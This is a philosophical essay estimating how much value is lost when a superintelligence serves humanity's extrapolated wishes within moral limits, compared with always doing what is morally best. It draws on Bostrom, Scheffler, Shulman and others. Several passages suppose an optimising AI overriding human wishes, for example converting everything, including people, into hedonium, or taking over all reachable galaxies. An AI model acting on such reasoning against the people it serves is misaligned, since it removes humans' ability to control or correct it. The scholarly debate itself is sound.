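# How much value is lost when an AI serves humanity within moral limits instead of doing what is morally best

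## The two AIs and the scale on which they are compared

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. If such a system gained the power to shape the long-run future, much would depend on the final goal its builders had given it. Writers on AI have argued since the early 2000s about what that goal should be. One proposal is an optimising AI, which always does whatever the true moral theory ranks as best. Another is a human-serving AI, which carries out what humanity would want on reflection but never does anything morally wrong. Most people would probably find the human-serving AI easier to live with. However, it would very likely leave the world less good than it could have been, because people want many things besides what is morally best. Estimates of that loss range from a tiny fraction of the achievable value to almost all of it.

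### Three goals for a superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) asks which goal engineers should give an AI if they could install any goal they liked. Bostrom thinks it would be reckless to install a particular moral theory. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a simple theory such as hedonism, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, leaves hard questions open, such as whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice the pleasure. Bostrom prefers to give the AI an abstract description of the standard it should meet and let it work out what the standard requires. Three of the goals he examines are relevant to the choice between the two AIs: doing what is morally right, carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes, and carrying out those wishes within the limits of what is morally permissible.

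The notion of extrapolated wishes comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request but not get him the diamond. Humanity's extrapolated wishes are what people would want if they knew more, thought better, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed in these ways together. If Fred wants to kill Steve, but only out of a hatred that he would repudiate after some reflection, the killing is not among his extrapolated wishes. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference among 10 percent of humanity might offset a muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to block an outcome than to steer the world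 towards a specific one.

Bostrom thinks people's wishes might turn out indifferent or even vile after all that refinement, and this is a large part of the appeal of telling the AI to do what is morally right. Such an AI would act rightly even if humanity wanted something odious. Its designers would also avoid some awkward decisions, such as whose wishes to include and how much agreement to require. But doing right might be terrible for people. If morality demands only the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn everything in reach, including human bodies, into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

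Bostrom proposed the third goal to make morality less demanding while keeping its protection. The AI must confine itself to morally permissible acts and, among those, "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer" (CEV is short for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition). An act is permissible if it is not wrong, even if a better act is available. Most people think it is fine, for example, to spend an evening with friends even if raising money for a hospital would do more good. Bostrom added a safety clause under which the AI shuts itself down if some part of the instruction has no clear meaning, if no objective moral truths exist, or if building an AI with this goal was itself wrong. Any estimate of the value the human-serving AI gives up must exclude these cases, because the AI shuts down before serving anyone.

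Bostrom observes that how much room the third goal leaves for human wishes depends on which ethical theory is true. It leaves plenty if morality amounts to a few basic prohibitions, but almost none if only the best act is ever permissible, in which case the human-serving AI does the same as the optimising AI. The two would also coincide if people, on reflection, wanted above all to bring about the morally best outcome. Katja Grace (2015) leans somewhat towards this view in *Superintelligence 24*, part of an online reading group on the book. She argues that, to the extent that people care about objective morality, an AI built on their extrapolated wishes would come to care about it too and would investigate what it is. The loss is therefore large only if morality is lenient and people, on reflection, mostly want something other than the morally best outcome.

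The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually entrust most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about morality and change their values as they learn. The blogger rejects the alternative of an AI that pursues some mild variant of present human values, arguing that it would probably miss almost all the achievable value. The human-serving AI would follow people's extrapolated wishes, which might differ greatly from their present ones, so this objection does not automatically apply to it. The size of the loss depends in large part on whether it does.

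### Putting numbers on futures

Calling one future 40 percent as good as another requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, provides a workable one. Extinction, where the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. This is how the future would turn out if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast. The percentile ties the top of the scale to what might really happen, whereas a theoretical maximum might be far beyond anything people could bring about.

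Gambles fix the values in between. Take some future F and compare the certainty of F with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction with probability 1 − *p*. If the two are equally good, then

*v*(F) = *p*.

A future is worth 0.5, for instance, if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Forethought calls any future worth at least 0.5 "mostly-great."

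Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, on an Earth restored to natural splendour. Most readers would be very reluctant to risk that world on a coin toss between extinction and something far better, which implies that they value it at more than 0.5 on this scale. Someone who would accept the gamble with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of the better outcome must value it at less than 0.001. Both people can think it a marvellous place to live while disagreeing about how much better things could get.

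Now let H be the future that the human-serving AI brings about. What the AI gives up is

value forgone = 1 − *v*(H).

Because gambles define the scale, the value forgone is the highest risk of extinction worth running to exchange H for the best feasible future. If it is 0.02, a 3 percent risk is too high. If it is 0.98, then on moral grounds alone it would be worth accepting a more than 90 percent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who thinks nearly all the value is lost is committed at least to the claim that such a gamble is a better prospect than H.

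The same construction covers uncertainty about what the AI would do. If H is a 50% chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.2, its value is 0.5. The scale also extends below zero, because a future with enough suffering could be worse than extinction. If H were such a future, the value forgone would exceed 1.

All this assumes that a moral view can compare any two prospects and that its comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Some moral theories don't meet these conditions. It does not assume that everyone must always produce as much value as possible, because a moral view can rank one future above another and still forbid the act that would lead to the better one, or permit people to choose the worse one. Forethought makes this point explicitly, and the comparison depends on it, since the human-serving AI is by definition permitted to produce less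 value than it could.

Measuring value as a share of the best feasible future can also obscure how much is lost. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) objects to Bostrom's claim that a good is nearly as great "in fractional terms". He argues that one galaxy's worth of forgone well-being would dwarf every immoral act yet committed on Earth, however many other galaxies did well. He compares the fractional defence to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. The human-serving AI may therefore come close to the best on this scale and still lose more value than anybody could defend.

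### Two meanings of "morally optimal"

Many moral theories contain constraints, which ban certain acts, such as killing, even when those acts would produce more good. On such a theory, the best feasible outcome can differ from the best outcome reachable without wrongdoing. They would differ, for example, if the AI could bring about the best future only by killing people who stood in the way. Writers use "morally optimal" for either outcome.

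The difference matters for the arithmetic. Let P be the best future that an AI could reach without doing wrong. The value forgone then splits into two parts:

1 − *v*(H) = [1 − *v*(P)] + [*v*(P) − *v*(H)].

The first bracket is the value lost to the constraints. Every AI that avoids wrongdoing loses this value, including an optimising AI that follows a theory with constraints, because such a theory ranks a forbidden act below a permitted one even when the forbidden act has better results. The second bracket is the value lost because the AI follows people's wishes when it could permissibly have done more good.

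If, for illustration, P is worth 0.9 and H is worth 0.3, the value forgone is 0.7, of which 0.1 is due to constraints and 0.6 to human wishes. A designer choosing between the two AIs should use the 0.6, since neither AI would break the constraints. The 0.7 measures how far the future falls short of its potential. On a moral theory without constraints, the first bracket is zero and the two figures are equal.

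### The reachable universe and three test futures

What the best feasible future contains depends partly on the resources within reach, and the expansion of space limits these. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could only ever reach places within a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, because distant galaxies recede faster and faster. He calls this sphere the affectable universe, since nothing people or their machines do can affect anything outside it. It contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, and the share shrinks with time. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that a replacement for that model could change the limits.

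Forethought estimates that this region contains 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. Bostrom writes of a hundred billion galaxies, which is closer to counts for the whole observable universe. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper by J. Richard Gott and colleagues, estimates that the observable universe holds about 170 billion bright galaxies, and that signals from Earth will pass only about 2 × 10²¹ stars, a fifth of Forethought's number. These differences hardly matter for the estimate. If the Milky Way has some 200 billion stars, it makes up between one part in ten billion and one part in a hundred billion of the reachable total, whichever count for the reachable region one uses.

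That lopsidedness suggests testing the competing answers on the following futures. In each, humanity has the Milky Way and does well there, but what happens everywhere else differs.

| Test future | The Milky Way | All other reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared future | Humanity keeps it | The AI uses them in the morally best way |
| Idle future | Humanity flourishes in it | They stay untouched |
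| Human-use future | People use it for what they want, without wrongdoing | People use them for what they want, without wrongdoing |

The shared future is structured like a compromise that Bostrom favours, with one galaxy reserved for humanity. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar deal, in which the nearby region is governed by present human values and distant space is used to produce as much value as possible.

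The idle future could come about without anyone planning it. In Bostrom's account of extrapolated wishes, the AI does not decide matters on which people would still irreconcilably disagree, and how to use the distant galaxies might be one of them. Some people might even choose the idle future. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which most of the cosmos should remain a nature preserve forever.

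In the human-use future, people want the distant galaxies and fill them with whatever they care about on reflection. Settlement can be as large in scale as in the best feasible future, so any shortfall in value must come from how people use the resources. A human-serving AI might bring about any of the three futures, if morality permits it and people turn out to want it.

Estimating the value lost requires working out what permissibility rules out, how much of the reachable universe human wants would use up, and how narrow the range of very good futures is. The value of each test future depends on which moral theory is true, and its likelihood depends on what people would do with resources they did not need for themselves. The last step is to combine these answers, allowing for uncertainty about the moral theory and the chance that either AI misses its aim.

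## What moral permissibility rules out and what it leaves open

How much value the human-serving AI can give up depends first on how poor a permissible act can be. Let W be the worst future the AI could bring about without doing wrong. Then

1 − *v*(H) ≤ 1 − *v*(W).

The part of the loss that comes from human wishes is at most *v*(P) − *v*(W), where P is again the best future an AI could reach without wrongdoing and W is the worst. If every permissible future is worth at least 0.95, the AI forgoes at most 0.05, whatever people want. If some permissible future is worth almost nothing, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the loss depends on what people choose. They have no particular reason to choose the worst permissible future, so the true loss may be far below the bound.

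### Only the best, or good enough

Under maximising utilitarianism, an act is permissible only if no other available act would produce more well-being. Every permissible future is then as good as the best one, so an AI that serves humanity within moral limits loses no value compared with one that does what is morally best. Human wishes can only decide between equally good acts. All three test futures, including the shared one, are wrong on this theory unless filling a galaxy with human lives would produce the most well-being.

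Bostrom accepts this consequence for his one-galaxy reserve. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom says that anyone who prefers the reserve lacks "an unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning a wish to avoid wrongdoing that nothing else can outweigh. Häggström also prefers the reserve, but he suggests that it might mean perhaps 10²⁴ beings thriving in the Milky Way where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If maximising utilitarianism is true, a designer who wants the reserve has to build something other than the human-serving AI.

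Some utilitarians, such as Alastair Norcross, make no basic distinction between right and wrong and only rank acts as better or worse. On their view, "permissible" in the AI's goal may not refer to anything definite, in which case the AI would shut down under Bostrom's safety clause.

The simplest way to widen the set of permissible acts is to require less than the best. On a satisficing view, which Michael Slote defended in the 1980s, an act is permissible if its results are good enough. If "good enough" means at least a share *s* of the best feasible value, the loss cannot exceed 1 − *s*, or 10 percent if *s* is 0.9. On a linear view, where twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value, the shared future easily passes this test. The idle future fails it badly because the Milky Way holds only a tiny share of the resources.

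But "good enough" could also mean a fixed level, such as a splendid life for everyone alive. The idle future meets that standard, yet on a linear view nearly all the achievable value is lost. So the threshold limits the loss only if it rises with what the AI can achieve. A morality of a few basic prohibitions, which Bostrom also calls satisficing, has no threshold of value, so it doesn't limit the loss.

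Ben Bradley pointed out in 2006 that satisficing also permits people to go out of their way to make things worse. A satisficing AI would be permitted to prevent a flourishing civilisation from arising in a distant galaxy, for no reason, provided total value stayed above the threshold. The natural fix is to excuse a less good act only when the better one would require a sacrifice from the agent.

### Permission to favour one's own projects

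That repair leads to the idea of a moral option, a permission to do less good than one could. Most people believe such options exist. For example, they admire someone who runs into a burning house to save a stranger, but they don't blame the neighbours who stay outside. Philosophers call the rescue supererogatory, meaning that it is good but not morally required.

Samuel Scheffler gave options an exact form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His "agent-centred prerogative" allows each person to count their own interests *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. A person may choose act *x* over a better act *y* as long as

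V(*y*) − V(*x*) ≤ *M* × C,

where V measures impartial value and C is what the person would sacrifice by doing *y* instead of *x*. With *M* at 100, someone may refuse to give up one unit of their own well-being when others would gain 90 units, but not when they would gain 110.

Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that this formula doesn't distinguish failing to help from doing harm. Under it, if a man may keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, he may also kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler's theory contained options but no constraints, and Kagan's example shows why most people who accept options want constraints too. An AI with only the options would be allowed to take resources that other beings need to survive whenever the gain to humans, multiplied by *M*, was larger than the harm. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan asked why, if avoiding a loss to the agent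 justifies letting a stranger die, avoiding an equal loss never justifies killing one. Philosophers have proposed many answers but haven't agreed on one.

It is also unclear whose permission the AI would be using. Scheffler's permission to do less than the best exists to protect people who have lives and projects of their own, and an AI might have neither. It would have to rely on humanity's permission, as a solicitor may carry out a will that leaves a fortune to a nephew when a hospital could have done more good with the money. This seems reasonable, but it is an extra assumption. Anyone who rejects it, and who thinks an AI with no life or projects to protect has no excuse for doing less good than it can, is left with something close to the maximising case.

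If we grant the assumption, ordinary morality seems to leave humanity a great deal of freedom. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that theories built on duties and rights often treat giving away one's own possessions as good but not required, and redistributing other people's as impermissible. If the reachable galaxies belong to humanity, people may give them away, keep them or ignore them, so all three test futures are permissible. On a linear view, the maximum loss is then almost 1.

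Scheffler's own formula permits much less at this scale. Suppose humanity could have one unit of well-being in the Milky Way and another ten from owning all the other galaxies, while the best use of those other galaxies would produce 20 billion. Even with *M* at a million, the prerogative permits a shortfall of only 10 million units, or 0.05 percent of the 20 billion. On Häggström's numbers, it would not even protect the Milky Way, because the best use of that galaxy would create at least 10²¹ times as much well-being as people would lose. Morality would then protect humanity's survival only through a constraint against killing or a limit on the total sacrifice it can demand, and neither obviously gives people a claim to distant space.

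### Do empty galaxies wrong anyone?

In the idle future, nobody lives outside the Milky Way, so nobody there has a complaint. Similarly, most people think a couple do nothing wrong by deciding against having a child who would have been happy. But they think it would be wrong to knowingly conceive a child certain to live in unrelieved agony. These judgments make up the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. If the asymmetry also applies to settling galaxies, the AI may leave distant space empty or settle it as people please, provided that the lives there are worth living.

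One defence of the asymmetry is that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." They add that a strict version has consequences few would accept. It would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and might give us a reason not to if doing so burdened people alive today. They expect weaker versions, which give existing people some extra weight, to attract more support.

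Defenders of the asymmetry must also explain why a possible child's misery counts against creating it while a possible child's joy does not count in favour. They can't just say that a child who never exists misses nothing, because such a child is not spared anything either. Johann Frick, who defends the asymmetry, compares creating people to making promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that more are kept. We also have reason to regret a broken promise, but not an unmade one. The comparison works well if a happy life is valuable only for meeting a standard that applies only once the person exists, but critics think a happy life is good in a way that a kept promise is not.

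There is also a problem with the view that good lives count for nothing while bad lives count against a future. It implies that 10³⁰ wonderful lives and one wretched one are worse than empty space, so an AI should prefer extinction to almost any large civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom describe an alternative, which they credit to Teruji Thomas, in which good new lives can offset bad ones but add nothing beyond that. An AI would then have a limited duty to create happy beings, enough to outweigh the bad lives across the whole future. If the Milky Way went well, the happiness there would probably be sufficient, and the other galaxies could stay empty.

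The asymmetry, as stated, is about duties, so someone can accept it and still believe that filling the galaxies with happy beings would make the world vastly better. For that person, the idle future is permissible but, on a linear view, close to worthless compared with the best future. On some person-affecting theories, new happy lives add no value, which changes how the value of each future is measured.

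Some environmental philosophers think that leaving space alone is a duty. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe 2022) explains their reasoning, which is that astronomical processes are the creative forces behind everything that exists, including life, and so deserve protection even where nothing lives. Of the three test futures, only the idle one would then be permissible. Baum and Owe doubt this view. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet would be good, and infer that turning dead planets into Earths would clearly be good. But turning Earth into a dead planet would kill billions of beings who already exist, while bringing life to a dead planet would create new ones. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can condemn the killing without feeling obliged to create new beings.

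### When doing more costs almost nothing

Options excuse people from large sacrifices. In 1972 Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Even a very undemanding morality can include this duty.

Giving up distant space might be about as small a sacrifice as the muddy clothes. Baum and Owe point out that humanity has sent just five probes out of the Solar System, and that its only other contact with what lies beyond is the light and other signals that reach Earth. They propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for existing life and using the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much value as possible. They take seriously the complaint that it would be unfair and too demanding to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love, but that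 complaint has little force when applied to galaxies nobody has visited. According to this argument, even a moderate morality requires people to secure an enormous good if the sacrifice is trivial. The idle and human-use futures would then be wrong, and the shared future would still be permissible. The loss would be very small, as in Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to give humans a tiny share of all resources and digital minds the rest.

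The argument is weakest where it moves from the pond to the galaxies, because the child in the pond already exists and the beings who might fill the galaxies don't. A closer parallel is a button that would fill a faraway galaxy with flourishing beings without burdening anyone. Defenders of the asymmetry will say it isn't wrong to leave the button unpressed, because there is no duty to create happy beings even when doing so burdens no one. Anyone who sees even a faint moral reason to press it will find refusing harder to defend, because there is no reason against pressing it.

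People may excuse the childless couple mainly because pregnancy and two decades of raising a child are heavy burdens, so the example doesn't settle the matter. An AI that can create happy lives without these burdens would not have that excuse. I suspect this argument is too quick to refute the asymmetry, but part of the asymmetry's appeal may well come from the ordinary burdens of having children.

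The argument also has no natural stopping point. If giving up one distant galaxy is trivial, so is giving up one of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars, and then another, until humanity has so little left that losing more would really hurt. That might be a few star systems. The difference between a few systems and a whole galaxy is negligible as a share of the best feasible future, but gigantic when measured in lives, as Häggström measures it.

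People might also care about what they are giving up. In the human-use future, they want the distant galaxies for their own purposes, so handing them over is a real sacrifice. The argument that the sacrifice is small is therefore strongest against the idle future, where no one has any use for the galaxies.

### All, nothing and the middle

Joe Horton described a puzzle in 2017 that could rule out the human-use future but leave the idle one permissible. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) presents it this way. Two children face a deadly threat, and a bystander can do nothing or sacrifice both arms to save either one child or both children. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains this by saying that the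 permission to do nothing protects the rescuer's interest in keeping her arms, so once she gives them up, she has no excuse for abandoning the second child.

Now suppose the AI can leave the distant galaxies empty, use them for what people want, or use them in the best way. If the cases are parallel, it may leave them empty or use them in the best way, but using them for what people want is wrong. Suppose also that the human-use future is worth 0.3 of the best one, and that people like it most, the empty future second and the best use least. Without the all-or-nothing verdict, the AI would choose the human-use future and forgo 0.7 of the value. With the verdict, the stricter rule against wrongdoing makes the outcome worse, because the AI would leave the galaxies empty and, on a linear view, forgo almost everything.

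Horton wanted to avoid the corresponding conclusion about the children, that someone who won't save both should save neither. He argues that a person who is willing to lose their arms to save one child can't cite that loss as an excuse, so they ought to save both, and if they won't, they ought to save one. Pummer objects that this implies nobody ever performs a supererogatory rescue, since anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it and was therefore obliged to. He adds that it implies that if a miser and a generous waverer both keep their arms, the waverer acts wrongly, because they were willing to give them up, and the miser does not.

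Pummer instead rejects the principle that if saving one is wrong and saving none is permissible, then someone who won't save both should save none. In his counterexample, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also spares another child the loss of a foot. Pressing either drops the person who presses it into a pit of red-hot coals. Pressing neither is permissible, and pressing the first is wrong because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button to let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if a person is not going to do the best thing, they have a conditional permission to do the next best thing or nothing.

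This account of the rescuer is convincing, but it does not allow the human-serving AI, as defined, to do the second-best act. The AI never does anything impermissible, and Pummer says explicitly that the conditional permission does not make the second-best act permissible outright. A designer could rewrite the goal so that the AI may do whatever is permissible given what humanity refuses to do, but that would be dangerous. Pummer notes that someone who is not going to refrain from murder ought to murder gently, so under the rewritten goal an AI serving people bent on murder could murder gently for them.

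The parallel is imperfect because saving the second child requires no sacrifice from the rescuer, whereas switching a galaxy from human purposes to the best use deprives people of whatever they wanted it for. Their interest is still at stake, so on Gordon-Solmon's explanation their permission still applies. But the argument does rule out waste. If people want a galaxy full of happy beings and don't mind what kind, the AI must choose the kind that does the most good. Human preferences about galaxies a billion light years away may be vague, and if so, this requirement could recover a good deal of value.

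### Who may claim the galaxies

So far we have treated the galaxies as humanity's to use. John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. If nobody else lives within reach, humanity could claim every galaxy without depriving anyone who exists now. But that would leave nothing for those who come later, whether they evolve elsewhere or begin as software on human machines.

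In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host" of far more powerful beings, such as advanced civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. These beings may have norms about how newcomers should behave, and humanity could have moral reasons to respect those norms. Bostrom thinks an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other Earthly beings "may be objectionable and unwise", and compares it to the selfishness of a person who pursues only their own interests. The norms may let each civilisation use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, but humanity alone would not decide how much.

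If he is right, the human-use future may be wrong even though it harms nobody within reach. But the argument depends on several assumptions. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, lists five, each of which depends on those before it. Some form of rationality must be a useful guide to how such beings think, at least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must also give humanity moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 percent. That would be too low to settle what is permissible, but high enough that a careful AI should take the argument into account.

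Digital minds raise a similar but more immediate problem. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They argue that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the digital minds would have a powerful claim to it when energy was scarce. Defenders of human privilege might reply that humans were there first and hold the power, or that a species may favour its own members as states favour their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom advise caution about such replies, because people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups.

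These claims arise only once the minds exist. Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom report, concludes that humans have a moral reason not to create beings who would outrank them in this way. An AI that followed his advice could keep the galaxies for humans without denying anyone's claim. If it first creates many digital minds and then reserves everything for humans, it seems much more likely to be acting wrongly. What a human-serving AI may permissibly do therefore depends partly on which minds it has already created.

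### The price of constraints alone

The part of the loss due to constraints, 1 − *v*(P), applies to both AIs. On a linear view, its size depends on how much of the reachable universe a constraint prevents from being put to its best use. The table is based on Forethought's counts of galaxies and stars, with all stars counted as equally useful.

| Constraint | Resources it takes out of the best use | Value lost |
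|---|---|---|
| Do not kill or dispossess anyone on Earth | The Solar System | About 1 part in 10²² |
| Do not take humanity's home galaxy | The Milky Way | About 1 part in 20 billion |
| Never risk creating a miserable life | Every place where the risk remains | Up to everything |
| Do not alter untouched nature | All the other galaxies | Nearly everything |

Familiar moral bans, such as those on killing and theft, protect beings who already exist. All such beings that we know of live around a single star, so respecting these bans sacrifices almost none of the value of the best feasible future. If these are the only constraints, nearly all of any large loss must come from people wanting something other than what is morally best.

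The third constraint causes a large loss of value only if it is absolute. Any civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would probably contain some miserable lives, so a ban on any risk of creating such lives would forbid settlement altogether. It would also forbid having children on Earth, which is a good reason to doubt that morality includes it. A duty to keep the risk low, or to make sure that good lives greatly outweigh bad ones, would sacrifice far less value.

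Even the ban on killing could mean losing almost all of the future's value, if a group of people could permanently stop the AI from leaving the Solar System and killing them were the only way past. This case is unlikely, because a superintelligence could probably persuade them, compensate them or go around them. A rule requiring every living person's consent before any space settlement would be a more serious obstacle, since a single refusal would prevent the settlement of other galaxies.

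## The case that the loss is small

A ban on taking humanity's home galaxy reduces the value of the best feasible future by about one part in 20 billion. Bostrom and several other writers have used such figures to argue that people can get nearly everything they want while nearly all of the achievable moral value is still realized. If they are right, an AI that serves humanity gives up almost no value, provided that people want only a small part of the universe and let the AI put the rest to its best use.

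### One galaxy held back

Bostrom starts from a case that looks hopeless for humanity, in which hedonism is true and only the best act is ever permissible. The optimising AI then turns everything it can reach into hedonium. Bostrom explained in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, that the AI might first make computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and then use it to run digital minds in euphoria. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. They would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

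He then changes the case so that the AI leaves the Milky Way to humanity and converts everything else. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible, and people and other animals could thrive in the Milky Way for billions of years. Humanity would give up very little instead of everything, and the total amount of pleasure would hardly change.

Bostrom concedes that the reserve is still wrong on the theory he assumes, so under that theory the human-serving AI would kill everyone, just as the optimising AI would. He thinks someone can give morality great weight and still prefer the reserve, which means not giving permissibility absolute priority. The human-serving AI can deliver the reserve only if morality lets people do somewhat less than the best. Even then, pleasure might be the only good, and the value lost would be the pleasure the Milky Way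 could have held minus whatever pleasure its inhabitants enjoy.

Bostrom also has a practical argument that works even for someone who cares about nothing except the moral outcome. A plan that requires everybody's death has poor prospects of adoption. If the reserve is worth 1 − *ε* of the full conversion, and the chances that builders carry out the two plans are *r* and *c*, then the reserve is the better plan to promote whenever

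*r*(1 − *ε*) > *c*,

taking the alternative to both plans to be worth nothing. With *ε* at one in 20 billion, almost any advantage in public support is enough. Bostrom adds that a campaigner need not deceive anyone, because she can say openly that the full conversion would be morally better and that the reserve is the best attainable compromise.

### Why the same reserve gives opposite answers

The arithmetic is short on a linear view. Let *N* be the number of reachable galaxies, and treat them all as equally useful. Count the best use of one galaxy as one unit of value. Let *h* be the value that humanity produces in the Milky Way and *q* the average value produced in each of the others. The future as a whole is then worth

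*v* = [*h* + (*N* − 1)*q*] / *N*.

In the shared future, *q* is 1 and the loss is (1 − *h*)/*N*. Even if human lives added nothing to the total, the loss would be 1/*N*, or one part in 20 billion on Ord's count of galaxies. In the idle future, *q* is 0 and the value achieved is *h*/*N*, so all but one part in 20 billion would be lost even if people used the Milky Way as well as anyone could.

The people in the Milky Way may live exactly the same lives in the shared future and the idle future, but the two futures justify very different gambles. Someone guaranteed the shared future should refuse to trade it for the best feasible future if the trade carried a one-in-ten-billion risk of extinction. On the linear view, someone guaranteed the idle future should trade it for only a one-in-ten-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

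Because *N* is so large, *v* is almost equal to *q*. Whether the loss is small therefore depends almost entirely on how well the rest of the universe is used, rather than on the size of the reserve. If people released half of the other galaxies to the best use and left half empty, about half the value would be lost. Bostrom supposes, without arguing for it, that people would agree to hand over everything outside the reserve. Whether they would depends on their extrapolated wishes.

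If we grant him that supposition, the result is hard to overturn by changing the astronomical assumptions. Ord's limit on the affectable universe is for a signal moving at the speed of light, and spacecraft would be slower. At a steady half of light speed, they could reach half as far, which means an eighth of the volume and about 2.5 billion galaxies. The loss from keeping the Milky Way would then be one part in 2.5 billion. If humanity instead kept a thousand galaxies, the loss would be one part in 20 million on the original count.

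If the reserve contains suffering, *h* can be negative. In Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter called skeptical_lurker pointed out that some moral systems cannot coexist even in different galaxies. One group might prize noble struggle and fill its region with hardship, and negative utilitarians, who aim to reduce suffering, would object wherever that region was. For the loss to reach 1 percent on the formula above, the reserve would have to be about 200 million times as bad as an optimised galaxy is good. Someone who weighs suffering heavily enough could think it is that bad. If no amount of pleasure can make up for suffering, the formula does not apply.

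A similar compromise on HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce's website, is meant to address this. Under it, sentient agents would occupy a sphere perhaps as large as the local supercluster of galaxies, surrounded by hedonium. On this account, negative utilitarians could accept very different futures as long as nobody created more experience below "hedonic zero", the point at which an experience becomes worse than neutral. This condition is stricter than any Bostrom places on his reserve, and people who value risk and struggle might not accept it.

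### A ten-thousandth for humans

Bostrom's example depends on hedonism, which most philosophers reject. Shulman and Bostrom extend the idea to other accounts of well-being by replacing hedonium with super-beneficiaries. They compare three ways of dividing resources.

| Policy | To humans | To super-beneficiaries | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
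| A | 100% | Nothing | Far below B | The most preferred |
| B | Nothing | 100% | The most preferred | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps 90% or more of A |

Policy C is generous by Bostrom's earlier standard. Applied to 20 billion galaxies, 0.01 percent comes to two million of them.

Robert Nozick described beings of this kind in 1974 and called them utility monsters. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to imply that everyone else should be sacrificed to a being that gains more from each sacrifice than others lose. Shulman and Bostrom find the name potentially offensive and think such beings will become feasible in several independent ways. A digital mind could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than a human brain, and so fit many years of experience into one. It could lack the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures.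 Its pleasures might also be more intense. There was an evolutionary reason for pain to be stronger than pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal improves them as much, but a designer could make joy as strong as the worst agony. If well-being is getting what one wants, a designer could also build minds whose wants are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

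The size of a mind may also affect how efficiently it turns resources into well-being. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, many tiny minds produce the most well-being in total, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened at about that scale, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence.

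Suppose super-beneficiaries produce *k* times as much well-being as humans do from the same resources. For a total utilitarian, policy A is then worth 1/*k* of policy B, and policy C is worth 0.9999 + 0.0001/*k* of B. If *k* is 1,000, A is worth a thousandth of B, and C is worth slightly more than 0.9999 of it. If *k* is 1, there are no super-beneficiaries and all three policies are equally good. An error about how efficiently digital minds could produce well-being therefore makes a huge difference to A's value relative to B but almost none to C's, which never falls below 0.9999 as long as digital minds do at least as well as humans.

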